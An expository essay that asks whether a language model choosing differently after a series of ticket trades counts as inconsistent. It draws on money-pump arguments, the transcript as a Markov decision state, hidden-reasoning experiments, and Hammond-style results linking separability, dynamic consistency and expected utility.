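# The transcript as decision state: are history-dependent choices by language models inconsistent?

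## Sequential choice, money pumps and how a language model replies

People use large language models to make choices as well as to answer questions, and they often ask for a series of choices in one conversation. Suppose a user tells a model that it holds a ticket to concert A, then offers a ticket to concert C in exchange. The model accepts. The user next offers a ticket to concert B in exchange for C, and the model accepts again. The user then offers A back in exchange for B and a fee of one dollar, and the model declines. But when the user opens a new chat, tells the model that it holds a ticket to B, and makes only that third offer, the model accepts.

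The options were the same on both occasions: keep B, or have A and a dollar less. Only what had happened earlier was different. Choosing differently from the same remaining options because of what happened earlier is called history-dependence. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, and several of its requirements on choices made over time seem to rule this out. But the model's transcript, which is the whole text it receives when it makes a choice, including its own earlier replies, was also different each time, and nobody calls a program inconsistent merely because different inputs lead to different outputs. Is the model's dependence on its transcript a failure of consistency, or is it ordinary dependence on a situation that includes a record of the past? It also isn't obvious which of the model's two choices would be the mistake, since declining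 keeps the dollar but leaves the model with a ticket it would pay to exchange if asked afresh.

### Decision trees and plans

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. The tree starts at a choice point, with one branch for each thing the agent can do there, and some branches lead to further choice points. The tree can also have chance points, where an event outside the agent's control determines which branch is followed. In the ticket case, for example, the user might toss a coin to decide whether to make a third offer. Each path ends in a final outcome, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

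The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Homer's Ulysses, who must sail past an island of sirens whose song makes him want to stay for good. In his decision tree, he first chooses, before the voyage, whether to have his crew tie him to the mast. If he does, he gets home with some humiliation and has nothing further to decide. If he sails unrestrained, he faces a second choice once he hears the song, between carrying on home and staying on the island.

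A plan, as *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it, specifies what to choose at every choice point that the agent can reach while following the plan. Ulysses likes best the plan of sailing unrestrained and then carrying on home. He has himself tied to the mast because he predicts that he would not go through with it. In the ticket case, if the user stops making offers as soon as the model refuses one, there are four plans at the start:

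- refuse the first offer, and keep A
- accept the first offer and refuse the second, and end with C
- accept two offers and refuse the third, and end with B
- accept all three, and end with A minus a dollar

A theory needs an agent's preferences to determine which of these the agent should follow. X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y. For a language model, this can simply mean that the model tends to pick X when the choice is between X and Y, without implying a feeling or even a stable inner state.

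### The standard money pump

The best-known argument that some preferences are irrational uses a series of trades much like the one with the tickets. The argument is against cyclic preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced the first example in 1955, and the name "money pump" dates from 1965.

Each preference in a cycle like this can have an intelligible reason. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker choosing between one, two and three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth, so C ≻ A.

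The drinker starts with A. A trader offers her C for it, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C, and she accepts that too. Finally, the trader offers A back in exchange for B and a small fee. If she prefers A to B, she should be willing to pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to have A rather than B. The trader can therefore set the fee low enough that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, where A⁻ is A minus the fee. She accepts again and ends up with A⁻, when she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

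The ticket offers follow the same order. If the model also accepts each of the first two swaps when the user offers them separately, those answers form the same cycle.

However, the drinker may not have foreseen the later offers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex owns one of three types of computer and has a hundred dollars. He gets three unanticipated opportunities to trade, pays a dollar each time, and ends with the type of computer he began with and 97 dollars. But people with faultless preferences can also lose money to a trader who knows what is coming. Someone might sell an umbrella for ten dollars on a sunny morning to a trader who has read the forecast, then buy it back for twelve in the afternoon. That person loses money because they lack information, which doesn't violate any rule of rational preference.

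Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. Suppose an agent knows what decision problem it faces and has two plans open to it. One plan amounts to refusing every offer and yields X, while the other yields something just like X but certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds, roughly, that if the agent prefers X, it is irrational to follow the second plan. The size of the loss and the likelihood of ever meeting such a trader don't matter, because the argument is meant to expose the structure of the preferences.

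With this condition added, an agent who knows the series can avoid the standard pump by reasoning backwards from the last offer. The pump works only on an agent who treats each offer as though it were the last. At the third offer, the coffee drinker would take A⁻ over B. So at the second offer, accepting means ending with A⁻, and refusing means keeping C. She prefers C to A, and presumably to A⁻, so she would refuse. At the first offer, accepting therefore means ending with C, and refusing means keeping A. She accepts, keeps C and pays nothing.

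That doesn't protect a drinker with cyclic preferences, since the trader can change the order of the offers. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the trader first offers to swap A for A⁻, which looks absurd. The drinker knows that if she refuses, he will offer B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. So her first choice is between A⁻ and B. She prefers A⁻, so she accepts the first offer and pays to keep what she already has.

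For a language model, the condition depends on what the transcript contains at the first offer. When the model with the tickets gave up A, the transcript contained nothing about a second or third offer. Even if the model had later paid the dollar, the loss would not have been a money pump in this strict sense. For it to be one, the user would have had to describe the whole series of offers before the first choice.

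### How a language model replies

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein explains how a language model generates text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about four tokens to every three English words. Given a text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In Goldstein's example, the text is "long explanations of AI are", and the model assigns 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant".

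The system then has to pick a token. It can always take the most likely one, which here is "dull". It can also sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so "dull" comes up in about four runs out of ten. Chatbots generally sample, often after excluding the least likely tokens. The system adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities for the next one, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

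In the ticket case, random sampling can produce different replies even when the history has no effect. Suppose the model's probability of accepting the third offer is 0.6 in both the long chat and the new one. A user who tries each chat once will still see two different answers 48 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.4, counted twice), so a single pair of conflicting replies is very weak evidence of history-dependence. A difference in the probabilities would show it, but estimating them takes many runs. Users can't always remove the randomness by setting the model to choose the most likely token. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the settings that control sampling, and that including them in a request has no effect on the output.

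At each new turn of a conversation, the system gives the model the entire conversation again, with the new message at the end. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history, including the model's last reply, with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI still charges the developer for all the earlier tokens as input, which is consistent with the model processing them again at every turn.

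According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the model's earlier replies in a request themselves. A researcher could therefore give a model a transcript that shows it swapping A for C and then C for B, though it made neither swap, and then present the third offer.

A model does not always receive the entire conversation. Its context window limits how much text it can take as input at once, and Anthropic's *Context windows* puts this limit at up to a million tokens for the company's larger-window models. As a conversation nears the limit, software may replace its earlier parts with a summary, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the input by default, while for older ones the system removes it. Two models may therefore be choosing based on rather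 different texts even when the visible chat is the same.

When the third offer arrives in the long chat, the model's input contains the first two offers and the model's acceptances, which are absent from the input in the new chat. A further, more formal claim is that the input text completely describes the state on which the model's choice depends.

Goldstein concludes that a language model's choices are bound to form cycles and so leave it open to money pumps. He derives this from the way models turn probabilities into words, not from a trading experiment. But he says the result applies mainly to choices made in response to separate prompts, and may not apply within a single continuous conversation. He suggests distinguishing the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts only for one conversation.

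### Two meanings of forward-looking consistency

A natural complaint about the model with the tickets is that it lacks forward-looking consistency and should have ignored the past and considered only what it could still get. "Forward-looking consistency" can mean either of two requirements, and an agent can satisfy one without the other.

Separability requires that a choice depend only on what the agent can still reach, not on the past or on branches no longer open. The backward reasoning about the coffee drinker relied on it. To predict her choice at the third offer, we compared A⁻ with B and ignored that she had started with A. Gustafsson calls his version Decision-Tree Separability. He assumes it through most of the book and answers its critics near the end.

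An agent is dynamically consistent if, when a choice arrives, it does what it earlier preferred to plan for that choice. *Dynamic inconsistency*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, gives an everyday example of a violation. On Tuesday someone decides that if she buys whisky on sale the next day, she should not drink it before the weekend, even if she is extremely tempted. On Wednesday she buys it, feels tempted and drinks it immediately. She had foreseen the temptation and planned for it, so new information doesn't explain the change. By contrast, a smoker who thinks on Tuesday that cigarettes are worth the money, and changes his mind on Wednesday after finding out that they cause lung cancer, is not being inconsistent, because he is responding to new information.

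The ticket case is direct evidence about separability, because the same two options remained in both chats. It doesn't show whether the model is dynamically consistent, because the user never asked it before the first swap what it planned to do if the third offer came.

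## The transcript as the state a model acts on

Suppose the model with the tickets accepts the third offer in 20 per cent of runs at the end of the long chat, and in 70 per cent of runs in a new chat. Let h stand for a transcript, y for a reply, and π(y | h) for the probability that the model replies y when it receives h. Then π(accept | long chat) = 0.2 and π(accept | new chat) = 0.7. The function π is the model's policy, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to every transcript.

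The token probabilities determine the policy. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and π(accept | h) is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that amount to accepting, such as "Yes please" or "Deal".

### Why nothing outside the transcript matters

After the model replies and the user sends another message, the next transcript is h followed by both. Each earlier transcript is the beginning of the present one, so if we know the present transcript, knowing the earlier ones doesn't help us predict the next reply. A process is memoryless if we can predict what comes next as well from its present state as from its whole past. A memoryless series of states is called a Markov chain.

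Any agent's choices become memoryless if we take its entire past as the state, so the argument so far is only a matter of definition. The claim about language models is more substantive, because a transcript leaves out most of the past, including whatever the model did in other chats, and what it leaves out has no effect on the reply. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word, so anything they want to use later has to be on the board. Software does store some intermediate calculations between tokens to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model would otherwise recompute all of them from the text.

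A decision state is the information a choice depends on. Once we know it, nothing else about the past changes the choice probabilities. The transcript is a decision state for a language model of this kind, but not necessarily for the user, who may remember a chat from last week and write the next message accordingly.

### Counting the states

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model that writes one token at a time, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. The states are all the texts that fit in the window.

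A model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens has 14 states, excluding the empty text, because there are two texts of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. From 01 the model can move only to 010 or 011. The text 011 fills the window, so the first token drops out when another is added, and the next state is 110 or 111. Each state has two possible successors, so at most 28 of the 196 entries in the 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities are above zero. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model on a sequence of 40 digits and filled in such a table by prompting it with every string of up to three digits.

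Nobody could write out the full transition matrix for a model in ordinary use. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, one estimate puts the number of non-zero entries at about 10 to the power of 9,632. Long transcripts practically never recur by chance, so we can predict little about how the model will reply in a new conversation just from knowing that the Markov chain exists. But a researcher can give a model the same transcript a thousand times, or change one line and run it again, which nobody can do with a person's past.

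### When the visible conversation is not the state

The transcript is exactly a decision state if the model's weights and sampling settings stay fixed and the text is its only input. The conversation on the user's screen often isn't a decision state, because the model may receive more or less text than the user sees.

When the software cuts a long chat, the user can still scroll up to the first swap, but the model no longer receives it. The deleted offer can then affect later replies only through text written before the cut, and a trader could exploit this by repeating an offer the model has no record of. Summaries add randomness if the model writes them by sampling, because two identical chats can then get different summaries and continue from different states.

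Agents, which are systems where a model uses tools over many steps, also change what they will read later. Manheim's *Context on Context* describes how they write notes to themselves, retrieve files and rewrite their own instructions. The model's next token still depends only on the text it has just received. But to predict what the agent will do five steps from now, we also need to know what is in the files.

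For some designs, the claim is false even for a single reply. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a model that carries a learned list of numbers from one interaction to the next. Information that is no longer in the text can still change a later prediction through those numbers, so two identical texts may lead to different probabilities.

Sampling settings also affect a model's choices. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that its starting probabilities already include the effect of these settings, which is harmless as long as the settings don't change. The effect can be large. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models factual records, asked them yes-or-no questions about the contents, and checked whether the sampler could pick the false answer. It could in only 123 of 480 cases for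 Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B. In the other cases, the sampling rule discarded the false answer before the draw. So if a researcher runs the long chat and the new chat with different settings, a difference in acceptance rates may be due entirely to the settings, not the earlier offers.

Hidden reasoning is the most difficult case for anyone who sees only the chat. Some systems keep it between turns, which makes it part of the state. Others delete it, so it can affect later turns only through the reply it led to.

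Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, compared deleting a model's reasoning after each turn with keeping it. They had four open-weight models host Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns they split each game into several copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular one of five words that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games with the reasoning deleted and 82 to 98 per cent with it kept. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, the pass rates were 2 to 26 per cent with the reasoning deleted and 16 to 82 per cent with it kept, so keeping the text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

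Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model that receives only the visible chat can't play properly. Suppose the letters so far are C, A and R with one blank, so the secret could be "cart" or "card", and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if it chose "cart" and no if it chose "card". The visible chat is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the chat gives the same probability of yes, which can't be both 1 and 0. The host could avoid this only by putting the word in the chat, which would spoil the game.

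### Can a model keep a choice it hasn't written down?

The theorem assumes that no hidden information carries over between turns. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, for signs of such carryover.

Researchers told each of 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, inserted a reply in which the model confirmed that it had done so, and asked whether the number was 1. They did this 200 times for each number from 1 to 10. If a model holds one number and answers honestly, its ten probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the sum was below 0.05 because they nearly always said no.

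A few sums were close to 1, but this is weak evidence that those models held a number. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, mostly because it answered yes to 7 in about 60 per cent of trials and to 6 in 20 per cent. Its sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

In another test, Huang and colleagues had a model secretly pick one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others by weight, length, volume, density or hardness. They stopped the game when no object fitted all the answers. GPT-4o mini never finished a game, and contradicted itself after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5 per cent of games. They conclude that the main obstacle is keeping track of the object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still finished only 27.5 per cent of games, so much of the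 failure must have some other cause.

Their last test was a magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers and follow instructions to copy, move and discard them. The one remaining number should then match one it had set aside. Without written reasoning, models succeeded in 0 to 26 per cent of trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini succeeded in only 54. A reasoning model can do the trick without having kept any numbers, because it can invent four when the final question arrives and work through the whole routine in writing.

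None of this proves that the transcript is the whole state, since a system with a private memory might also play these games badly. The better argument comes from how the models work, and Shkolnikov tested it more directly. He told Gemma and Qwen to choose one of ten options secretly and answer only "DONE". At that point, every run had the same transcript, and so the same internal state. A model might always favour 7, but it couldn't have chosen 7 in one run and 3 in another. When he then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. When the text stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. He also had a model pick an option by sampling and put the result in the transcript. Its later answers matched that pick about 99 per cent of the time.

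This changes how we should interpret another experiment. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models pick a secret number from a list of ten for a guessing game. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which number it had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed in about 43 per cent of turns, and they concluded that its internal goal drifts. Shkolnikov objects that there was no choice to drift away from, and that each question produced a fresh answer from a new text. When he wrote the choice into the context, the drift almost disappeared. I think he is right about this set-up, because no hidden text carried the choice forward. If so, the model with the tickets has no private memory of giving up A either. It has only the lines that record the swap, and those lines would be the same if a researcher had written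 them.

### State summaries

People rarely describe a choice by its full transcript. They say that the model held B and could exchange it for A at a cost of a dollar. This is a state summary, a description coarser than the transcript that treats many transcripts as the same state. If φ(h) is the summary of transcript h, then φ is detailed enough to serve as a decision state when

π(a | h) = π(a | h′) for every choice a, whenever φ(h) = φ(h′).

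In other words, once we know the summary, the rest of the transcript makes no difference to the choice.

In the ticket case, a summary of current holdings and remaining offers fails this test. The long chat and the new chat have the same summary, but the model accepts with probability 0.2 in one and 0.7 in the other. A finer summary that also records which ticket the model held first might pass. A coarser one will do worse. For most of their analysis, Pethkar and colleagues use only the last token to predict the next one, though they acknowledge that this assumption doesn't hold in practice. If both ticket chats end in a question mark, their last token is the same as that of a question about the weather.

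History-dependence is therefore always relative to a summary of the transcript. A model chooses differently "from the same remaining options" when two transcripts share a summary but lead to different choice probabilities. If the summary is the full transcript h, two transcripts share it only when they are identical, and then the choice probabilities are identical too. History-dependence then disappears by construction, whatever the model does, and it would also disappear for a program that accepted an offer whenever the transcript had an even number of letters.

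*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, for standard designs, different texts almost surely lead to different internal activations (the numbers the model computes to make its prediction). So we shouldn't expect a summary that merges different transcripts to match the model's internal state exactly. But different activations can still lead to nearly the same probability of accepting, and we have to measure whether they do for a given pair of transcripts.

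### Prediction, payoffs and what an agent cares about

So far "state" has meant what we need to know to predict the agent's behaviour, but researchers also use the word for what matters to future payoffs. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn which actions earn the most reward, the strictest version of this idea is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes two states as bisimilar when every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where a summary of the room could keep the position and dirtiness of each dish and ignore the wallpaper.

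Suppose that only the final ticket and the money count as reward, and that the user's later behaviour doesn't depend on the earlier swaps. Then the two ticket chats are bisimilar at the third offer. Whichever answer is better in one is better in the other, so the model gains nothing by answering differently. If the user had promised during the long chat to buy B for fifty dollars the next day, the chats would not be bisimilar, and refusing to give up B might be sensible. The chats would still not be bisimilar if the model ignored the promise, because the promise would affect the payoffs even though it wouldn't help us predict the reply.

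An even coarser summary may be enough to choose well. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives an example in which four observations can be merged into two because the observations merged together have the same future value, although the merged process is no longer memoryless.

"State" can also include any feature of an outcome that the agent cares about. Someone who gave up a friend's gift of a ticket may mind paying to get it back in a way that someone who never had it wouldn't. For that person, ending with A minus a dollar is a different outcome after starting with A than after starting with B, even though the ticket and the money are the same. Philosophers call deciding which differences make two results different outcomes "outcome individuation", and they disagree about how much of the past it may include.

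Even if the transcript predicts the model's behaviour, that doesn't tell us what matters for future payoffs or what the model, or the person it acts for, cares about. Suppose a misspelling in the user's first message lowers the probability of accepting from 0.7 to 0.6. We need to know about the misspelling to predict the reply, so it belongs in the decision state. But it doesn't change what the model can get from then on, and presumably no one cares about it as part of the final outcome. The probabilities alone can't tell us whether the drop from 0.7 to 0.2 in the long chat is a similar accident of wording or reflects some concern about paying for a ticket the model once had for free.

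## Depending on history and departing from a plan

Suppose the user had described all three ticket offers at the start and asked the model what it would do if the third one came. We could then compare that plan with the model's replies to the third offer in the long chat and at the start of a new chat. If the model accepts in the new chat and declines in the long one, its choice depends on history. If it planned to accept but declines in the long chat, it departs from its plan.

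The difference is easier to see when chance is involved. Imagine a game that starts with a random draw, which ends the game with no prize 75 per cent of the time. The other 25 per cent of the time, the player chooses between 3,000 dollars for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars. The player knows all of this in advance.

Suppose an agent prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 when that is the only choice it faces, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, because in both comparisons the chance of winning the larger prize is four-fifths of the chance of winning the smaller one. The preferences are easy to understand, since giving up a certain 3,000 is a real sacrifice, while 20 and 25 per cent are both small chances, so the agent may as well try for the larger prize.

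In the game, these two preferences lead to different choices. A plan to take the sure money gives a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. A plan to gamble gives a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2), so before the draw the agent prefers the plan to gamble. But if it gets through the draw, it would prefer the sure money if it considered the remaining choice on its own.

### Three conditions on choices in a tree

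Let A be the sure 3,000, B the gamble, and Q the result of losing the draw, which here is winning nothing. We write pA + (1 − p)Q for the lottery that gives A with probability p and Q otherwise. A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B when the choice between them is the only one it faces. A ≻ₙ B means it prefers A to B when it reaches that choice partway through a tree, at choice point n.

Separability requires the agent to treat the choice at n as if it were new:

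A ≻ₙ B exactly when A ≻ B.

Economists usually call this condition consequentialism. In *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, Sarin and Wakker (1998) describe it as making choices that do not depend on risks forgone in the past.

Dynamic consistency compares the choice at n with the agent's earlier view of it:

A ≻ₙ B exactly when, at the start, the agent prefers the plan of choosing A at n to the plan of choosing B at n.

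Nobody can observe such a preference directly. Etchart-Vincent therefore compares, in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (2002), the agent's choices in the tree with its choices in a version where it must commit before any chance event. In the game, the user would ask for a binding answer before the draw. The agent also needs to have planned for the situation it ends up in. Hill argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2013) that the relevant contingencies are the ones the agent itself envisages, not those a theorist picks out. If a model has planned only for "an offer of A for a dollar", it's debatable whether that plan covers an offer that comes after two swaps.

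Reduction requires the agent to judge a plan only by the overall odds of each outcome, however many stages the plan has. The agent prefers the plan of choosing A at n to the plan of choosing B exactly when

pA + (1 − p)Q ≻ pB + (1 − p)Q.

We already relied on reduction when we treated the plan to gamble as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. An agent that enjoys or hates suspense might not treat the two as equivalent.

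### How the conditions lead to expected utility

In expected utility theory, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. One of the theory's axioms is independence:

A ≻ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)Q ≻ pB + (1 − p)Q,

for all lotteries A, B and Q and every probability p above zero. In other words, mixing two options with the same third prize in the same proportion should not change which of them is better. Most rival theories drop or weaken this axiom, according to Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a review of the field.

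The agent in the game violates independence, because it prefers A to B but prefers a 25 per cent chance of B to a 25 per cent chance of A. No set of utilities can produce both preferences. If the utility of nothing is 0, preferring a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives the opposite inequality, 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

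An agent that meets all three conditions in every tree can't have preferences like these. Suppose it prefers A to B when it faces only that choice. By separability, it also prefers A on arriving at n. By dynamic consistency, it preferred the plan of choosing A to the plan of choosing B at the start. By reduction, it therefore prefers pA + (1 − p)Q to pB + (1 − p)Q. The same steps work in reverse, so it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers the first mixture to the second, as the independence axiom requires.

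Separability means that the agent has the same preference inside the tree as it has when the choice is isolated. Dynamic consistency means that it also has this preference at the start, when it compares plans. Reduction turns this preference between plans into one between lotteries. If the agent can also rank all lotteries without cycles, and its ranking is continuous, which roughly means that very small changes in probability don't make its preferences jump, then it maximises expected utility.

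The economist Peter Hammond established this result in the 1980s. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, state it as a theorem with only two main conditions, consistency and consequentialism, but their "consistency" includes reduction. It requires that the agent use a single ranking of lotteries to pick its plan in every tree. Etchart-Vincent lists reduction separately. In her version, an agent with a complete and continuous ranking that satisfies reduction and separability is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence.

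Each condition looks reasonable on its own. Lotito recounts an argument from 1968 in which Howard Raiffa asked two questions about a game of this kind. If you get through the draw, should your choice depend on what you would have received by losing it? And if you have to announce your choice five minutes before the draw, should it differ from what you would choose five minutes after? Anyone who answers no to both accepts separability and dynamic consistency, which, together with reduction, imply independence.

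Someone who wants to keep the common-ratio preferences has to give up at least one condition. Fewer people have chosen to give up reduction than the alternatives, partly because doing so complicates calculating with probabilities in a tree. An agent that gives up reduction might prefer the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 when each lottery involves a single draw, yet plan to take the sure money in the two-stage game, and then take it. Such an agent is both separable and dynamically consistent in the game.

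Sarin and Wakker show that an agent can depart from expected utility more systematically if the order of events may matter to it. One of their agents is unsure of the probabilities, so it considers a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. This agent can reason backwards through a tree, satisfying separability and dynamic consistency, and use the same kind of rule to evaluate complete plans. The theorem therefore doesn't show that separability and dynamic consistency alone force an agent to maximise expected utility.

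### Four combinations

Most of the debate concerns agents that keep reduction, and so have to choose between separability and dynamic consistency. Before the draw, a separable agent with the common-ratio preferences plans to gamble, because it prefers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If it gets through the draw, it considers the choice afresh and takes the sure 3,000. This choice does not depend on the agent's history, but it departs from the agent's plan, even though the agent has learned nothing it had not allowed for in advance.

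Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended a different kind of agent, whose choices still depend on risks it has already borne. After surviving the draw, which had a 75 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing, this agent can take a sure 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. It still takes the earlier risk into account, so it compares a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 with a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, as it did at the start, and gambles as planned. If someone offers it the same choice with no draw beforehand, it takes the sure money, so it is history-dependent as well as dynamically consistent.

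An agent can also fail both requirements. Suppose an agent has 200 dollars and knows that a user will offer it the same bet twice, to win 120 dollars or lose 100 on a fair coin toss. It plans to take the first bet and stop if it loses. It loses but takes the second bet anyway. When a user opens a new chat, tells the agent that it has 100 dollars and offers a single bet on the same terms, it declines. Its choice therefore depends on the earlier loss and departs from its plan. New information can't explain the change, because the agent knew that it might lose and learned nothing about the second toss from losing the first.

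| Agent | When offered the choice alone | Plan at the start | On reaching the choice | Separable? | Dynamically consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility agent that prefers the sure money | Takes 3,000 | Take 3,000 | Takes 3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Separable agent with common-ratio preferences | Takes 3,000 | Gamble | Takes 3,000 | Yes | No |
| Machina's agent | Takes 3,000 | Gamble | Gambles | No | Yes |
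| Agent that continues after a loss | Declines the bet | Stop after a loss | Takes the bet | No | No |

Choices that depend on history can therefore be dynamically consistent or inconsistent. Machina's agent takes history into account in order to keep to its plan. The agent that bets again after losing also does, but it breaks its plan.

When there are only two options, an agent whose plan differs from its choice in isolation violates exactly one of the two requirements, because its choice on arrival must match one and conflict with the other. If the plan and the isolated choice agree, the agent satisfies both requirements or violates both. The agent that bets again after a loss declines the second bet both in its plan and when it faces the bet afresh, so unusual preferences about risk can't justify its choice.

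In the ticket case, we assumed that the model accepts the third offer in 20 per cent of runs in the long chat and 70 per cent in the new one. Suppose the user had instead asked for a binding plan at the start. If the model had planned to accept in 20 per cent of runs, its rate in the long chat would match its plans. If it had planned to accept in 70 per cent, its rate in the long chat would conflict with both its plans and its choices in the new one.

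The wording of the question about plans matters too, because some agents foresee that they won't carry out the plan they like best. Economists call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will follow. Ulysses is sophisticated when he has himself tied to the mast. In the game, a sophisticated agent with common-ratio preferences knows that it would take the sure 3,000 after the draw. If a user asks what it will do, it says that it will take the 3,000, and it later does so.

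Lotito counts this agent as dynamically consistent because it follows the plan it adopted, and says it violates reduction instead. Etchart-Vincent says it can violate dynamic consistency because it would have preferred to gamble, and that following a plan chosen for its feasibility is only a weaker "behavioural consistency". The definition used here concerns the plan the agent preferred, so the sophisticated agent belongs with the separable agent that departs from its preferred plan. To learn which plan the agent prefers, a user has to ask which one it would choose if its answer were binding, not only "What will you do?"

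### Why past risks might still matter

The joint theorem seems to favour expected utility because departing from one's own preferred plan looks like a clear fault, but Machina objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. Before the draw, the agent's ranking of the sure money and the gamble already depended on the 75 per cent chance of nothing that came with them. Independence rules out this dependence before the draw and separability rules it out afterwards, so someone who rejects independence has no reason to accept separability. Gul and Lantto report Machina's view that the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant.

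His best-known example is about a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. The coin comes up heads, so the treat should go to Abigail. Benjamin points out that she preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail, and asks her to toss again. If she looked only at what she could still do, she would have to agree, and if the coin came up heads again, she would have to agree again. She refuses because Benjamin has had his chance. Her refusal depends on a toss that is already over, but it follows her original plan.

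The mother's case involves fairness, while the agent in the game cares only about money. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most of the debate has concerned attitudes to risk and ambiguity, but analogous considerations apply to fairness. It is easier to explain why the past matters to the mother than why the agent in the game should find 3,000 dollars less attractive after a lucky draw, which isn't obvious.

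Gul and Lantto reply to Machina with a weaker form of separability. They suggest that if past risk matters because the agent has lost or gained something by it, it shouldn't matter when the agent has lost and gained nothing. Suppose an agent likes two lotteries, P and R, equally and better than anything else on offer. It can take P straight away, or toss a coin and get R on tails and a choice between P and R on heads. After heads, P and R are both still available and nothing better has appeared, so the agent has no cause for disappointment or elation. P should therefore still be acceptable, and so should the plan of tossing the coin and taking P on heads, which amounts to an even mixture of P and R.

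They prove that this weaker condition is equivalent to a property called betweenness for agents that have a continuous ranking, prefer better odds of better prizes, and satisfy reduction and dynamic consistency. If an agent with this property is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

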